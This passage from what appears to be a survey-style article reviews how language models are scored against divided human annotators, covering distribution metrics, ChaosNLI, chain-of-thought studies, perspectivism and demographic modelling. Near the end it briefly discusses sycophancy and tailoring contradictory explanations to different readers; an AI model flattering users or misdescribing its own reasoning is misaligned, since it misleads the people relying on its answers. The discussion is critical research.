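Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Suppose people split 60/40, model A's distribution is 100/0, and model B's is 55/45. Both models give the majority label the higher probability, so they have the same accuracy. Model A's distance from the human distribution is ½ × (0.40 + 0.40) = 0.40, and model B's is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05.

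Another common measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, builds on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution predicts answers drawn from another:

KL(p, q) = Σ p × log₂(p / q)

KL divergence is infinite for model A, because A gave no probability to an answer that 40% of people chose. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with m, the average of the two:

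JSD = ½ × KL(p, m) + ½ × KL(q, m)

Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Some researchers take its square root, which they call Jensen-Shannon distance. Both are abbreviated "JSD", so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Soft accuracy also has two versions. One sums the smaller of p and q for each label, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance. The other, which Muscato and colleagues give in their study of hate speech, sums the product of p and q for each label.

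| | Model A (100/0) | Model B (55/45) | Exact match (60/40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.236 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Soft accuracy (smaller of the two) | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Soft accuracy (product) | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The product version ranks model A above a model that matches people exactly. A model scores highest by giving all its probability to the most popular label, so this version rewards the overconfidence that distribution scores are supposed to penalise.

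All these measures need enough annotators. Suppose the true split in the population is 60/40 and a model predicts exactly that. With three annotators, the observed shares can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the model will appear to be off by 0.23 on average. The average apparent error falls to 0.17 with five annotators and 0.04 with 100. Much of the distance between a model and a small group of annotators can therefore be sampling noise.

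ChaosNLI has enough annotators for a fair test. Nie and colleagues had a second group of 100 people label 200 items from each part of the dataset. Their agreement with the first group shows how closely a model could be expected to match it. The table gives Jensen-Shannon distances from the first group.

| | Stories | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second group of 100 people | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.070 |
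| Best model | 0.213 | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| Equal probability for every label | 0.321 | 0.383 | 0.302 |

Two random samples of 100 from the same population would differ by roughly 0.04 with two possible answers and 0.06 with three. The two groups differed by little more than this, which is strong evidence that the splits are stable. Their majority labels were less stable and differed for 14% of the MNLI items, presumably because a small change in a close vote can reverse it.

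The models did much worse, and on MNLI none of them beat simply giving every label equal probability. They were BERT and similar systems from around 2019, trained to predict a single label. Their accuracy was about 90% on the items where people agreed most and closer to 50% where people agreed least. Nie and colleagues therefore question the value of improving accuracy on the low-agreement items, where a model is mostly predicting which side of a divided group is slightly larger.

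### An exam marked against a divided panel

Medical educators have long used a divided panel to mark clinical reasoning. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe an exam for situations where the right decision is uncertain. An examinee reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then receives a new piece of information and decides how it changes the likelihood that the diagnosis or treatment is right. A panel of experts has already answered the same questions, and the examinee earns credit for agreeing with them:

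credit = experts who chose the answer / experts who chose the most popular answer

If ten experts split six, three and one, their answers earn 6/6 = 1, 3/6 = 0.5 and 1/6 = 0.17.

This differs from asking a model to match the spread, because each examinee gives only one answer and does best by always choosing the panel's favourite. Someone who answered at random in the panel's proportions would average 0.77 on this question. The test uses the spread to set the credit for less popular answers, but it doesn't reward examinees for knowing that experts are divided.

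*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) tested language models on 750 of these questions from ten datasets. According to AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*, models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek often did worse than senior residents (doctors late in their specialist training) because they were overconfident. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would compare with doctors.

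Lineberry and colleagues objected in 2013 that this scoring gives credit for an expert's mistake. If the one dissenting expert had misread the case, an examinee who misread it the same way would earn 0.17. An examinee with a better answer that no expert had thought of would earn nothing.

A larger panel reduces the credit given for an isolated mistake. If one expert in a panel of 20 misreads the case and 12 choose the most popular answer, the mistaken answer scores only 1/12, or about 0.08. A larger panel doesn't help when several experts share a misconception.

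Defenders can also point to evidence that the scores are consistent and rise with experience. In *The validity and reliability of script concordance test in otolaryngology residency training*, the test had a reliability of 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the expert panel outscored the residents. But high reliability doesn't rule out a shared mistake, and experts have an advantage if their own answers are part of the marking scheme. In the six-three-one example, the ten experts would average 0.77 against the full panel, but only 0.70 if each were marked against the other nine.

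### Whether reasoning helps models predict disagreement

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This could help them predict disagreement, because they can consider the case for each answer. But developers often train such models on problems with one correct answer, which could make their predictions worse.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared three ways of using models. The first used DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it to represent training with verifiable rewards, which are given for answers that a program can check. The other two used comparable models trained on human feedback, which either answered directly or reasoned first (chain-of-thought). They tested each approach with five model sizes, prompts with and without examples, and two ways of getting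 a prediction, for a total of 60 setups.

The three tasks were to detect hate speech, classify emotions and choose the more helpful of two chatbot responses. Models estimated the share of annotators who would give a particular label. Asking a model for a percentage worked much better than having it answer ten times and counting its answers.

Ni and colleagues paid special attention to items on which at least a third of the annotators were in the minority. The table shows the average total variation distance on these items between the percentages the models stated, without seeing any examples, and the spread of the annotators' judgements.

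| | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | DeepSeek-R1 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Chain-of-thought helped the models trained on human feedback, which did better than the R1 models on every dataset. But the R1 models did better than direct answers on four of the five datasets, so the table doesn't show that they would have predicted disagreement better without reasoning. On randomly chosen items, where people mostly agreed, the comparison was mixed.

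None of the averages in the table is good. The minority on these items was always between a third and a half, so a program that answered "50%" every time would be off by at most 0.17. The comparison is unfair to the models because the researchers selected items with close splits, but it shows how often the models predicted agreement where there was little. A small model trained on thousands of human labels had a distance of only 0.094 on the chatbot responses.

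To understand the difference, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where DeepSeek-R1 and its counterpart made different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the annotation guidelines and predicted as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the other model took people's different backgrounds into account. In effect, R1 treated a descriptive task as a prescriptive one. This may come from training on mathematics and code, as Ni and colleagues suggest, but 40 cases from one pair of models can't establish the cause. The R1 models also date from early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

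### What a chain of thought changes

A chain of thought might help because of its content or because of how a particular model responds to it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separated the two by giving one model's reasoning to another. They tested seven open models on ChaosNLI, in all 49 combinations of a model that wrote the reasoning and a model that read it.

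Differences between the chains of thought explained 99% of the variance in accuracy on the MNLI items, and models that read the same reasoning nearly always chose the same answer. The chain of thought explained only 8.7% of the variance in Jensen-Shannon divergence, while the model that read it explained 83%. Chen, Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning determines a model's top answer but has little effect on how the model spreads probability among the alternatives.

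The accuracy result is easy to understand because a chain of thought usually ends by stating its answer. When the researchers cut the reasoning off halfway, it explained only 4% of the variance in accuracy. The second model was probably relying more on the stated answer than on the argument for it.

The low figure for divergence is harder to interpret because it measures how much the seven chains of thought differed in their effect, so it would be low even if all of them helped equally. Almost every combination did move closer to the human distribution after reasoning.

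The way Chen, Hu and colleagues calculated probabilities is also a problem. A language model gives each possible answer a raw score. The usual formula, softmax, would turn scores of 20, 18 and 16 into probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The researchers instead divided each score by the total, which gives about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so the probabilities look almost even when the model strongly favours one answer.

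Their results suggest that this happened. Before reasoning, the seven models' divergences on MNLI were between 0.077 and 0.095. Squaring the distance that Nie and colleagues found for equal probabilities on the same items gives about 0.09, so the models' calculated distributions were probably close to an even split. (The appendix defines the square-root version of the measure, but if the reported figures were square roots, the models would have come almost as close to people as a second group of 100 people did.) After reasoning, the range was 0.072 to 0.083, a small improvement. A check with softmax gave similar results, but it seems to have used a setting that also flattens the probabilities, so it is unclear how much reasoning changes the probabilities that a model would normally use.

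A chain of thought may contain useful information about disagreement even if the model's final probabilities don't reflect it. In *Threading the Needle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) extracted the statements for and against each possible answer. They gave these to an LLM judge, which ranked the answers from most to least plausible, and compared its ranking with the one implied by human labels or ratings. The table shows Kendall's tau for one judge when it was given only the supporting statements from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

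| | No explanations | Statements from R1 | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (VariErr) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Social situations | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Common sense | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The extracted statements improved the ranking on all three datasets. Human explanations did best on the sentence pairs, where annotators had explained specific labels. On the other two datasets, where people had left fewer and vaguer comments, human explanations did worse than no explanations. Supporting statements helped more than opposing ones, possibly because the models were vague when they rejected an answer.

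The judge became better at ranking answers by how many people would choose them, but hardly better at predicting the share of people who would choose each one. On the sentence pairs, the statements from R1 reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance between the judge's predictions and people's answers only from 0.264 to 0.255.

### Training on the spread of highlights

Researchers can apply the same idea to reasons by recording the share of annotators who highlighted each word. Muscato and colleagues trained models to detect hate speech using several versions of the human highlights. The hard version kept the words that a majority had marked, the union version kept every word that anyone had marked, and the soft version weighted each word according to how many annotators had marked it. The hard and union setups used the majority label, while the main soft setups used the label distribution.

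The table shows results for a method that trains a model's attention weights to resemble the human highlights. The overlap score measures how closely the model's highlight matches a single human reference. The ranking score (AUPRC) is higher when the model gives more weight to the words that people marked. Divergence measures how far the predicted label distribution is from that of the annotators' labels, so lower is better.

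| | Overlap score | Ranking score | Label divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, hard | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.180 |
| English, union | 0.484 | 0.764 | 0.124 |
| English, soft | 0.530 | 0.798 | 0.120 |
| Portuguese, hard | 0.716 | 0.831 | 0.061 |
| Portuguese, union | 0.321 | 0.763 | 0.063 |
| Portuguese, soft | 0.429 | 0.814 | 0.048 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer versions generally do better. This holds for label distributions, but the results for highlights are mixed. Soft training gave the best ranking score in English, while hard training gave the best overlap and ranking scores in Portuguese.

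Another setup makes the English results harder to interpret. It combined majority labels with randomly sampled words in place of the human highlight, and had an overlap score of 0.557, the highest of any English setup. Its label divergence was 0.131, almost as low as with soft labels. If random words can produce the highest overlap score, the English overlap scores are poor evidence that a model learns more from one kind of human highlight than another. The lower divergence may also have come from something other than learning how annotators disagreed.

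The experiment used one random seed, so it can't show how much the scores would change if the researchers trained the same models again. The significance tests compared hard scores with soft scores rather than hard training with soft training, so they can't show whether the two kinds of training differ reliably. Even between hard and soft scores, there was no significant difference in English. All the models were versions of BERT, which is much older and smaller than current LLMs, and the datasets had only two or three annotators per item.

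Soft training can misrepresent the annotators' judgements, as it did on the post about liberals and immigration. The soft model gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7 and "hate speech" 0.3, roughly the reverse of the annotators' two-to-one split in favour of "hate speech". It also highlighted all nine words that at least one annotator had marked. The hard model chose "hate speech" and highlighted exactly the same words as one of the annotators. Muscato and colleagues see the soft model's longer highlight as a better record of diverse reasons, but no annotator had marked more than eight of the nine words.

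### Whose spread, and in answer to what question

A label distribution describes the judgements of the people who answered. Nie and colleagues recruited online workers, and about 40% of candidates for the sentence-pair task failed the entry test. The close match between their two groups shows that another sample of similar workers would split in the same way, but a different population might not.

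Chen, Liu and colleagues looked for such differences using 15 items that four separate groups had labelled. When they compared the groups two at a time, the label shares were identical in only 2.2% of cases, and the labels had the same order of popularity in 43.3%. Some of the groups were very small, which weakens this evidence. Four people can't split 60/40, so their shares would often differ from those of 100 people even if both groups came from the same population.

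The distribution also depends on the wording of the question. Nie and colleagues asked whether a statement was "definitely correct", whereas Jiang and colleagues asked whether it was most likely to be true. Someone who thinks a museum exhibit probably attracts thousands of visitors could answer "undecided" to the first question and "true" to the second without changing their mind.

A defender of the view can reply that survey researchers have the same problem and deal with it by reporting whom they asked and what they asked. A majority label depends on the same choices, and it also doesn't show how close the vote was. This reply is convincing when the aim is to predict how a particular population will respond. It doesn't settle which population a model ought to match, and averaging over everyone may obscure groups that consistently disagree.

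### Mistakes in the spread

Matching the spread is a poor standard wherever someone can check the answer, because the spread can also include mistakes, which the model will reproduce. Suppose 40% of reviewers overlook the false claim about the solutions of r² + r − 2 = 0. A model that gives the claim a 40% chance of being true matches the reviewers exactly, but it should have rejected the claim.

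For less clear-cut tasks, the size of the minority is some evidence of whether its members made mistakes. Nie and colleagues regularly tested their annotators on easy items that nearly everyone had labelled the same way. Even after practice, the annotators gave the expected answer only about 92% of the time. Mistakes alone could produce a split like the 93 to 7 for the woman with headphones, though some of those seven people may have thought that headphones usually mean music. The 50/50 split over the parachute is too even to come from mistakes at that rate.

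Nie and colleagues blocked people whose answers to the easy items differed too often from the majority's. This removes careless workers, but it could also remove people who consistently demand more or less evidence than others do. Jiang and colleagues found legitimate explanations for unusual answers even on items where all five original annotators agreed. The risk is smaller in ChaosNLI, where an item counted as easy only if more than 95% of about 50 people agreed on the answer.

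Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's clusters are better evidence against random mistakes, which would rarely cluster around a second answer. But a common misreading would form a cluster too. Plank acknowledges that researchers need to separate mistakes from real variation, and says those working on the problem have largely overlooked this. Label shares alone can't separate the two, because they don't record why anyone chose a label.

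### The right shares for the wrong reasons

The lack of reasons also makes it harder to judge whether a model's reasoning is human-like. A model might predict 55/45 for the parachute item because it has learned that people often split on sentence pairs with similar wording. It would score almost perfectly without considering whether a person gliding with a parachute is escaping danger, which is presumably what the annotators disagreed about.

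Even a model that understood both sides would differ from the people it matched. Half of the annotators answered "true" and half "undecided", and each may have been quite sure. A model that reports a 50% probability describes the group but doesn't reason like any of its members. That description can still be useful, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski want models to pass such uncertainty on to later systems, which can then decide how to handle a conclusion people are likely to dispute.

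Someone who accepts this objection could ask models to match the spread of reasons as well as labels. Soft highlights attempt this, but they record each word separately, so they don't show which words each annotator marked together. In the invented three-word example, each annotator marked a different pair of words, so every word has a weight of 2/3. The weights would be the same if two annotators had marked the whole text and the third had marked nothing.

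Keeping each highlight whole would preserve the difference, but it would require many more annotators. A ten-word sentence has 1,023 possible highlights even if everyone marks at least one word. A hundred people are enough to estimate how a population divides among three labels, but if they highlighted words instead, many of them could give a highlight that nobody else gave.

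## The view that each person or group has its own standard

Researchers can also keep each annotator's judgements separate and record who gave them, which shows whether the same people keep dissenting. In an invented example, ten people judge posts, and every post of one kind gets seven "not offensive" labels and three "offensive" labels. The three dissenters may change from post to post, or they may always be the same people, who share an experience that the others lack. The label distribution is 70/30 in both cases, but in the second, a model that answers "not offensive" is wrong by the same three people's standards every time.

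Perspectivism is the view that researchers should keep and use these separate judgements. In *Truth Is a Lie*, an early influence on this view, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued that outside mathematics truth is relative and closely tied to agreement. They proposed collecting many people's annotations of the same sentence to capture the range of reasonable interpretations. This proposal is close to matching the spread, because it describes the crowd as a whole.

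Later work paid more attention to who the annotators were. According to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), Basile and colleagues argued in 2021 that evaluation should take disagreement into account, and traced it to differences between people, ambiguous items and context. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2021) then formalised perspectivism, proposing that models integrate different viewpoints instead of reducing them to one label.

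Perspectivism doesn't depend on Aroyo and Welty's claim about truth. Someone could believe that every post either is or isn't hateful and still want to know whose judgements a model matches.

### The argument for separate standards

The argument starts from the premise that people's judgements differ systematically with their experience and values. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) cites a study in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but posts in African American English as more toxic. Xu and Jurgens cite another study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics.

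The second premise is that merging judgements makes the majority's standard look like everyone's. If one group supplies most of the annotators, it can decide nearly every label by majority vote, and the labels won't show that anyone disagreed. That group could still be a minority of the people the model will affect. Perspectivists conclude that researchers should keep the separate judgements and score a model against each.

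This conclusion follows only if the differing judgements also deserve to count. Annotators who see little harm in insults to a group they don't belong to may be applying a consistent standard, but a platform could still decide not to adopt it. Keeping their judgements separate at least makes that decision visible.

Perspectivists have often argued that disagreement contains information that improves models. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) think this justification is too weak. They argue that researchers should preserve variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German) because it reflects the plurality of human values, whether or not it improves a model. They focus on preference datasets, in which people compare or rate a model's responses. In two such datasets, more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and less than a quarter of that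 disagreement was purely annotation error. Many public datasets nevertheless have one annotator per item or publish only a merged label.

The argument for valuing annotators' differences for their own sake is strongest when they differ over values, such as how much empathy a response should show. It seems weaker when they differ over how much evidence would show that a museum exhibit attracts thousands of visitors. The argument covers only legitimate differences, not mistakes.

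*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation and concludes that using a single truth is a choice about who has authority. Organisations build that choice into their procedures before any labelling begins, when they recruit annotators, write instructions and decide whom to pay. Workers who fear losing pay may give the answer they think the client wants. If so, publishing every annotator's labels won't recover their real opinions, because the pressure to agree has already shaped the labels. The review gathers evidence that workers do this but doesn't measure how often.

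### Whose highlights models match

Most of this literature is about labels. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) provides the most direct evidence about reasons. Its annotators came from six groups, combining three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White) with two age ranges (under 36 and over 37). After exclusions, 744 people remained, each of whom labelled about ten items and highlighted the words that supported each label. The items were 480 sentences from customer reviews, 263 from film reviews and 500 multiple-choice questions about common sense. Every item had one annotation from each group.

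Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues compared highlights only on the 522 items where all six groups had chosen the same label, so disagreement about labels couldn't explain differences in the highlights. White annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to other groups'. Young Black annotators' highlights were the least similar on both sets of reviews, but not on the common-sense questions.

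They then tested 16 language models from the BERT era. They produced highlights for each model by tracing its output back to the words that had contributed to it, and separately by combining its attention weights across layers. To account for differences in how much people highlighted, they matched the average length of a model's highlights to that of the group it was compared with.

On the reviews, the models' highlights generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except among White annotators on film reviews, where the younger group had the higher median score. The groups differed little on the common-sense questions. With the first method, the average F1 score was 0.29, and the average gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054, almost a fifth of that score. A model that matched a group's labels well did not necessarily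 match that group's highlights well, so comparing only labels could miss the gap.

Larger models predicted labels better but usually matched people's highlights less well, although the result depended on the method and dataset. They also did not have smaller gaps between groups. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also report better matches for distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. The evidence is weak because only two of the four distilled models scored above the average for all 16 models.

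The gaps are hard to interpret. Even if all six groups had the same true score, sampling error would make one come first and another last. With an independent standard error of 0.02 for each group, the expected gap between them would be about 0.05. The direction of the age difference is better evidence, since older annotators came out ahead in five of six comparisons. But six flips of a fair coin would give at least five heads 11% of the time. Agreement among the 16 models adds little, because all of them were compared with the same people.

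The design also can't show whether each group has its own standard, because only one person from each group annotated each item. Two young Black annotators might highlight the same sentence in much the same way, or they might differ as much as annotators from different groups do.

### Newer models and the same highlights

*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) used the highlights from the film reviews and common-sense questions to test three newer models, GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B. The models' highlights matched those of older White annotators best. This time the gap was larger on the common-sense questions, where the earlier models had shown little difference. The result suggests that the problem persists in newer models, but both studies used the same annotators, so any peculiarity of those annotators would affect both.

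Yang and colleagues also told the models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as "a 25-year-old Caucasian male". This did not make the models' highlights match the corresponding group's significantly better. The models mostly marked the same words whichever of 12 identities they were given (alpha between 0.63 and 0.89). On hate speech, 11 of 21 identities significantly improved Mistral-Medium's labels, but none significantly improved any model's highlights.

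*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern in conclusions, with different people and a different task. It compared models' judgements of what is legally reasonable with those of human respondents. The models' judgements were closer to those of older, White, male and more educated people. The differences were modest but consistent across model families.

### Scoring by person and by group

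On this view, a model should predict how each annotator would judge an item. Xu and Jurgens describe two common designs. In one, the model processes the text once and has a separate output for each annotator. In the other, it learns a list of numbers for each annotator that represents their habits, and combines this with the text. The second design works better when there are thousands of annotators who have each labelled only a few items, because the model can also learn from the labels of people with similar habits. Other methods, such as NUTMEG, estimate a separate label for each group.

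Researchers can then compare the predictions with each annotator's judgements, average the scores within each group and report the lowest. In this invented example, group A has 70 annotators and group B has 30:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with group A | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Score with group B | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Average over all annotators | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Worst-served group | 0.50 | 0.66 |

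Model 1 wins on the average and Model 2 wins clearly for the worst-served group.

A low score can also mean that a group's members disagree with each other, which makes them hard for any model to match. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring minority regret, the gap between a model's score for a minority and the best score any model could achieve for that minority. If the best possible score for group B were 0.70, Model 1's regret would be 0.20 and Model 2's would be 0.04. Researchers would have to estimate the best possible score.

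These numbers don't determine what would be fair. Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness evaluations in this field report gaps between groups but don't specify which gaps are acceptable. An evaluator still has to decide how much accuracy for group A is worth giving up to improve accuracy for group B.

The same procedure works for highlights, but only if the model makes a separate prediction for each person. If it gives one highlight for everyone, scoring that highlight against each person separately can still favour one that nobody gave. In the earlier three-word example, each annotator marked a different pair of words. A model that marks words 1 and 2 has an overlap of 1 with the first annotator and 1/3 with each of the others, for an average of 0.56. A model that marks all three words has an overlap of 2/3 with each annotator, so it does better both on average and for the person it matches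 least.

### How much demography explains

If demographic groups had distinct standards, members of the same group should agree noticeably more with each other than with outsiders. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three datasets of offensive or unsafe text. Overall agreement between annotators ranged from 63% to 71%, and belonging to the same group raised it by at most 3.1 percentage points. No single characteristic, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same item.

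Groups can differ substantially even when percentages like these are small. Suppose 70% of one group and 60% of an equally large group find a post offensive. Group membership then explains only about 1% of the variation, and two people from the same group agree 55% of the time, compared with 54% for people from different groups. If group membership explained 6.2% of the variation, with two equal groups and an evenly divided item, the gap between the groups would be about 25 percentage points. Demography may therefore be a poor predictor of an individual's judgment and still matter to a company that wants to know how a group will react.

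Wang and colleagues make a similar reply. When they gave language models each annotator's demographic profile and had them reason about it, accuracy in predicting individuals' judgments hardly changed (0.587 without the profile, 0.588 with it). But the models better predicted the share of people who would find a post offensive, with mean squared error falling from 0.263 to 0.235 for groups and from 0.191 to 0.128 for all annotators together. Wang and colleagues explain that individual quirks cancel out in an average, which makes small group differences easier to detect.

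Part of the improvement may come simply from varying the answers across annotators. A model given only the post presumably gave the same yes-or-no answer for every annotator, so its predicted share of "yes" answers would be 0% or 100%. If 70% of people find a post offensive, a model that answers "yes" for a random 80% of them will predict that share more accurately than one that answers "yes" for all of them, despite using no information about them.

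Other studies suggest that the effect of an annotator's characteristics depends on the text. Maurer and colleagues analysed four datasets of harmful language with a statistical model that allowed each annotator to be generally stricter or more lenient. In two of the datasets, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but several had effects in combination. In one dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. In another, women tended to give higher ratings to texts with slurs related to prostitution.

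The method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so effects that disappear may still exist. In a third dataset, the strongest predictors of toxicity ratings were whether annotators were happy to see a comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These hardly explain the ratings, because they are almost the same judgement.

The clearest evidence for individual differences comes from *Beyond Demographics*, in which Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict ratings by 2,614 annotators on five tasks, including politeness and sentiment. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but adding an identification number improved them much more. Once the model had the number, the demographic details added almost nothing. They also did not meaningfully improve predictions for annotators the model had not seen in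 training. The details had mainly helped with people whose combination of characteristics was unique, because for them it worked like an identification number.

### Stereotypes and small groups

These results make it risky to treat a group's average as the standard of each member. Xu and Jurgens call this an ecological fallacy, which means inferring something about an individual from a fact about their group. Munir and colleagues add that datasets often reduce identity to a few coarse categories. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues saw this problem during recruitment, when many people listed as Latino described themselves as White in the survey. They replaced these participants, which made the groups more clear-cut but less representative of the population.

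Models can turn such categories into caricatures. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B to judge a post as someone with no formal education, its reasoning began "I ain't never been to school much", and it called the post offensive. It called the same post hate speech when judging as a person with higher education, and normal when judging as a right-wing person. More detail doesn't reliably help. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding attributes to a prompt can reduce a model's agreement with people.

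A perspectivist can reply that group membership is useful for checking a model's results even if it predicts individual judgements poorly. Researchers can score the model against each person's judgements, then see whether the people it matches least well tend to belong to the same groups. They can do this without assuming that members of a group think alike.

Estimating a group's standard requires enough annotators from that group. If a group makes up 10% of the annotators and researchers assign annotators to items at random, an item with three annotators has a 73% chance of having none from that group. With nine annotators, the chance is still 39%. Maurer and colleagues warn that a dataset can look representative overall while many of its items have annotators only from majority groups. Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting by quota, as survey researchers do. Maurer and colleagues would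 spend the budget selectively, for example by having many women from different backgrounds judge slurs aimed at women.

Scoring a model against individuals has a limit, because people aren't fully consistent. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four tasks in which annotators changed their answer about 25% of the time when they judged the same item again. If the questions are yes-or-no and these changes are random departures from each person's usual answer, a model that knew every usual answer would match only about 85% of their judgements.

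### What people's own words add

If demographic categories are too coarse, researchers could use what annotators say about themselves. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, tested this with 212,000 verdicts from 13,000 users of a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers trained a model to predict a user's verdict on a new conflict from up to five of that user's other comments, chosen for their similarity to that conflict. In some tests, they used only comments containing a certain kind of personal statement.

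| Comments given to the model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 0.56 |
| Demographics | 67.4% | 0.59 |
| Attitudes | 66.1% | 0.57 |
| Experiences | 66.7% | 0.56 |
| Relationships | 67.8% | 0.56 |
| Any similar comments | 71.4% | 0.63 |

The model had learned something about when people blame the poster, although its accuracy was only slightly higher than that of a program that always answered "not in the wrong", which was the verdict about 70% of the time. That program's F1, averaged over the two verdicts, would be only about 0.41, which is lower than the model's.

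A user's earlier comments on similar situations were more useful than any one kind of personal statement. The comparison somewhat favours the unrestricted comments, because many users had fewer than five comments of a given kind. About 75% of the most useful comments contained none of the four kinds of personal statement, so the model may have learned more from how people judged earlier conflicts than from what they said about themselves. This supports the view that individuals have their own standards, at least for moral verdicts, and suggests that annotators' past judgements are a better guide to those standards than a demographic questionnaire.

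### Reasons tailored to the reader

A model that can predict each person's reasons could also produce the answers people want to hear. Henderson and colleagues warn that someone could use such a model to describe a conflict in the way a particular person is least likely to oppose. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a related failure called sycophancy, in which models give answers that match a user's stated preferences even when the user is wrong.

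Tailoring explanations to each reader can also make them unfaithful. Suppose a model labels a post offensive, then generates one explanation in which the reason was a slur and another, for a different reader, in which the slur was irrelevant and the reason was a threat. Each reader might find their explanation plausible, and each explanation would score high against that reader's own rationale. But the explanations contradict each other, so at least one misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

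Perspectivists don't have to accept this kind of tailoring. Predicting that a reader would cite the slur is different from claiming that the slur determined the model's answer, and evaluators can ask for the prediction alone. In other cases, the system is meant to suit the user. Kraus and Kroll argue that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, as with a summary of a meeting's main points, developers should test the model on judgements that represent those users.

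Where a system must give everyone the same answer, Xu and colleagues suggest following the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it. A model could likewise give every reader its decision and reasons, then describe how other people would judge the case and why. But if the model includes any reason that someone holds, it could present a careless misreading alongside a serious objection.

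## The view that any defensible line of reasoning should count

An annotator's honest reason may be a serious objection or a careless misreading, so an evaluator who keeps everyone's reasons still has to decide which ones are good. A fourth view holds that the only test of a model's reasoning is whether competent people would accept it as valid, even if no annotator reasoned the same way.

For example, two annotators who had read a complaint about winter gave different reasons for judging "I'm so sick of summer" false. A model might give a third reason, that people seldom tire of a season that ended months ago. That reason would score poorly against either annotator's explanation, but most readers would probably accept it.

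The olympiad benchmark OMIBench includes a score that gives full credit for any correct method. Reviewers can check each step of an unfamiliar mathematical proof, but the standard is harder to apply when competent people reach incompatible conclusions from the same facts.

### Whether evidence permits more than one conclusion

Philosophers disagree about whether people who draw different conclusions from the same evidence can all be rational. *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield, 2014) defends permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. The opposing view, uniqueness, is that a body of evidence supports at most one rational attitude towards any claim.

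Roger White argued for uniqueness in 2005. Suppose the evidence in a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. The juror could then take a pill that produces one of these beliefs at random, and would seem no less likely to reach the truth than by studying the evidence carefully. White thinks this is absurd and concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

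Schoenfield replies that people have different epistemic standards, roughly their rules for moving from evidence to belief. One juror might give more weight to a simple explanation and another to eyewitnesses. A juror expects her own standards to lead her to the truth, but she doesn't expect that of a pill. Simpson argues in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* (2017) that this reply fails. One difficulty is that a juror who admits that other standards are equally rational seems to have little reason to trust her own.

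Thomas Kelly, another permissivist, argues that people can reasonably differ in how they balance believing truths against avoiding errors. In the museum example, the annotator who accepted that thousands of people visit the exhibit took a greater risk of error than those who wanted visitor numbers.

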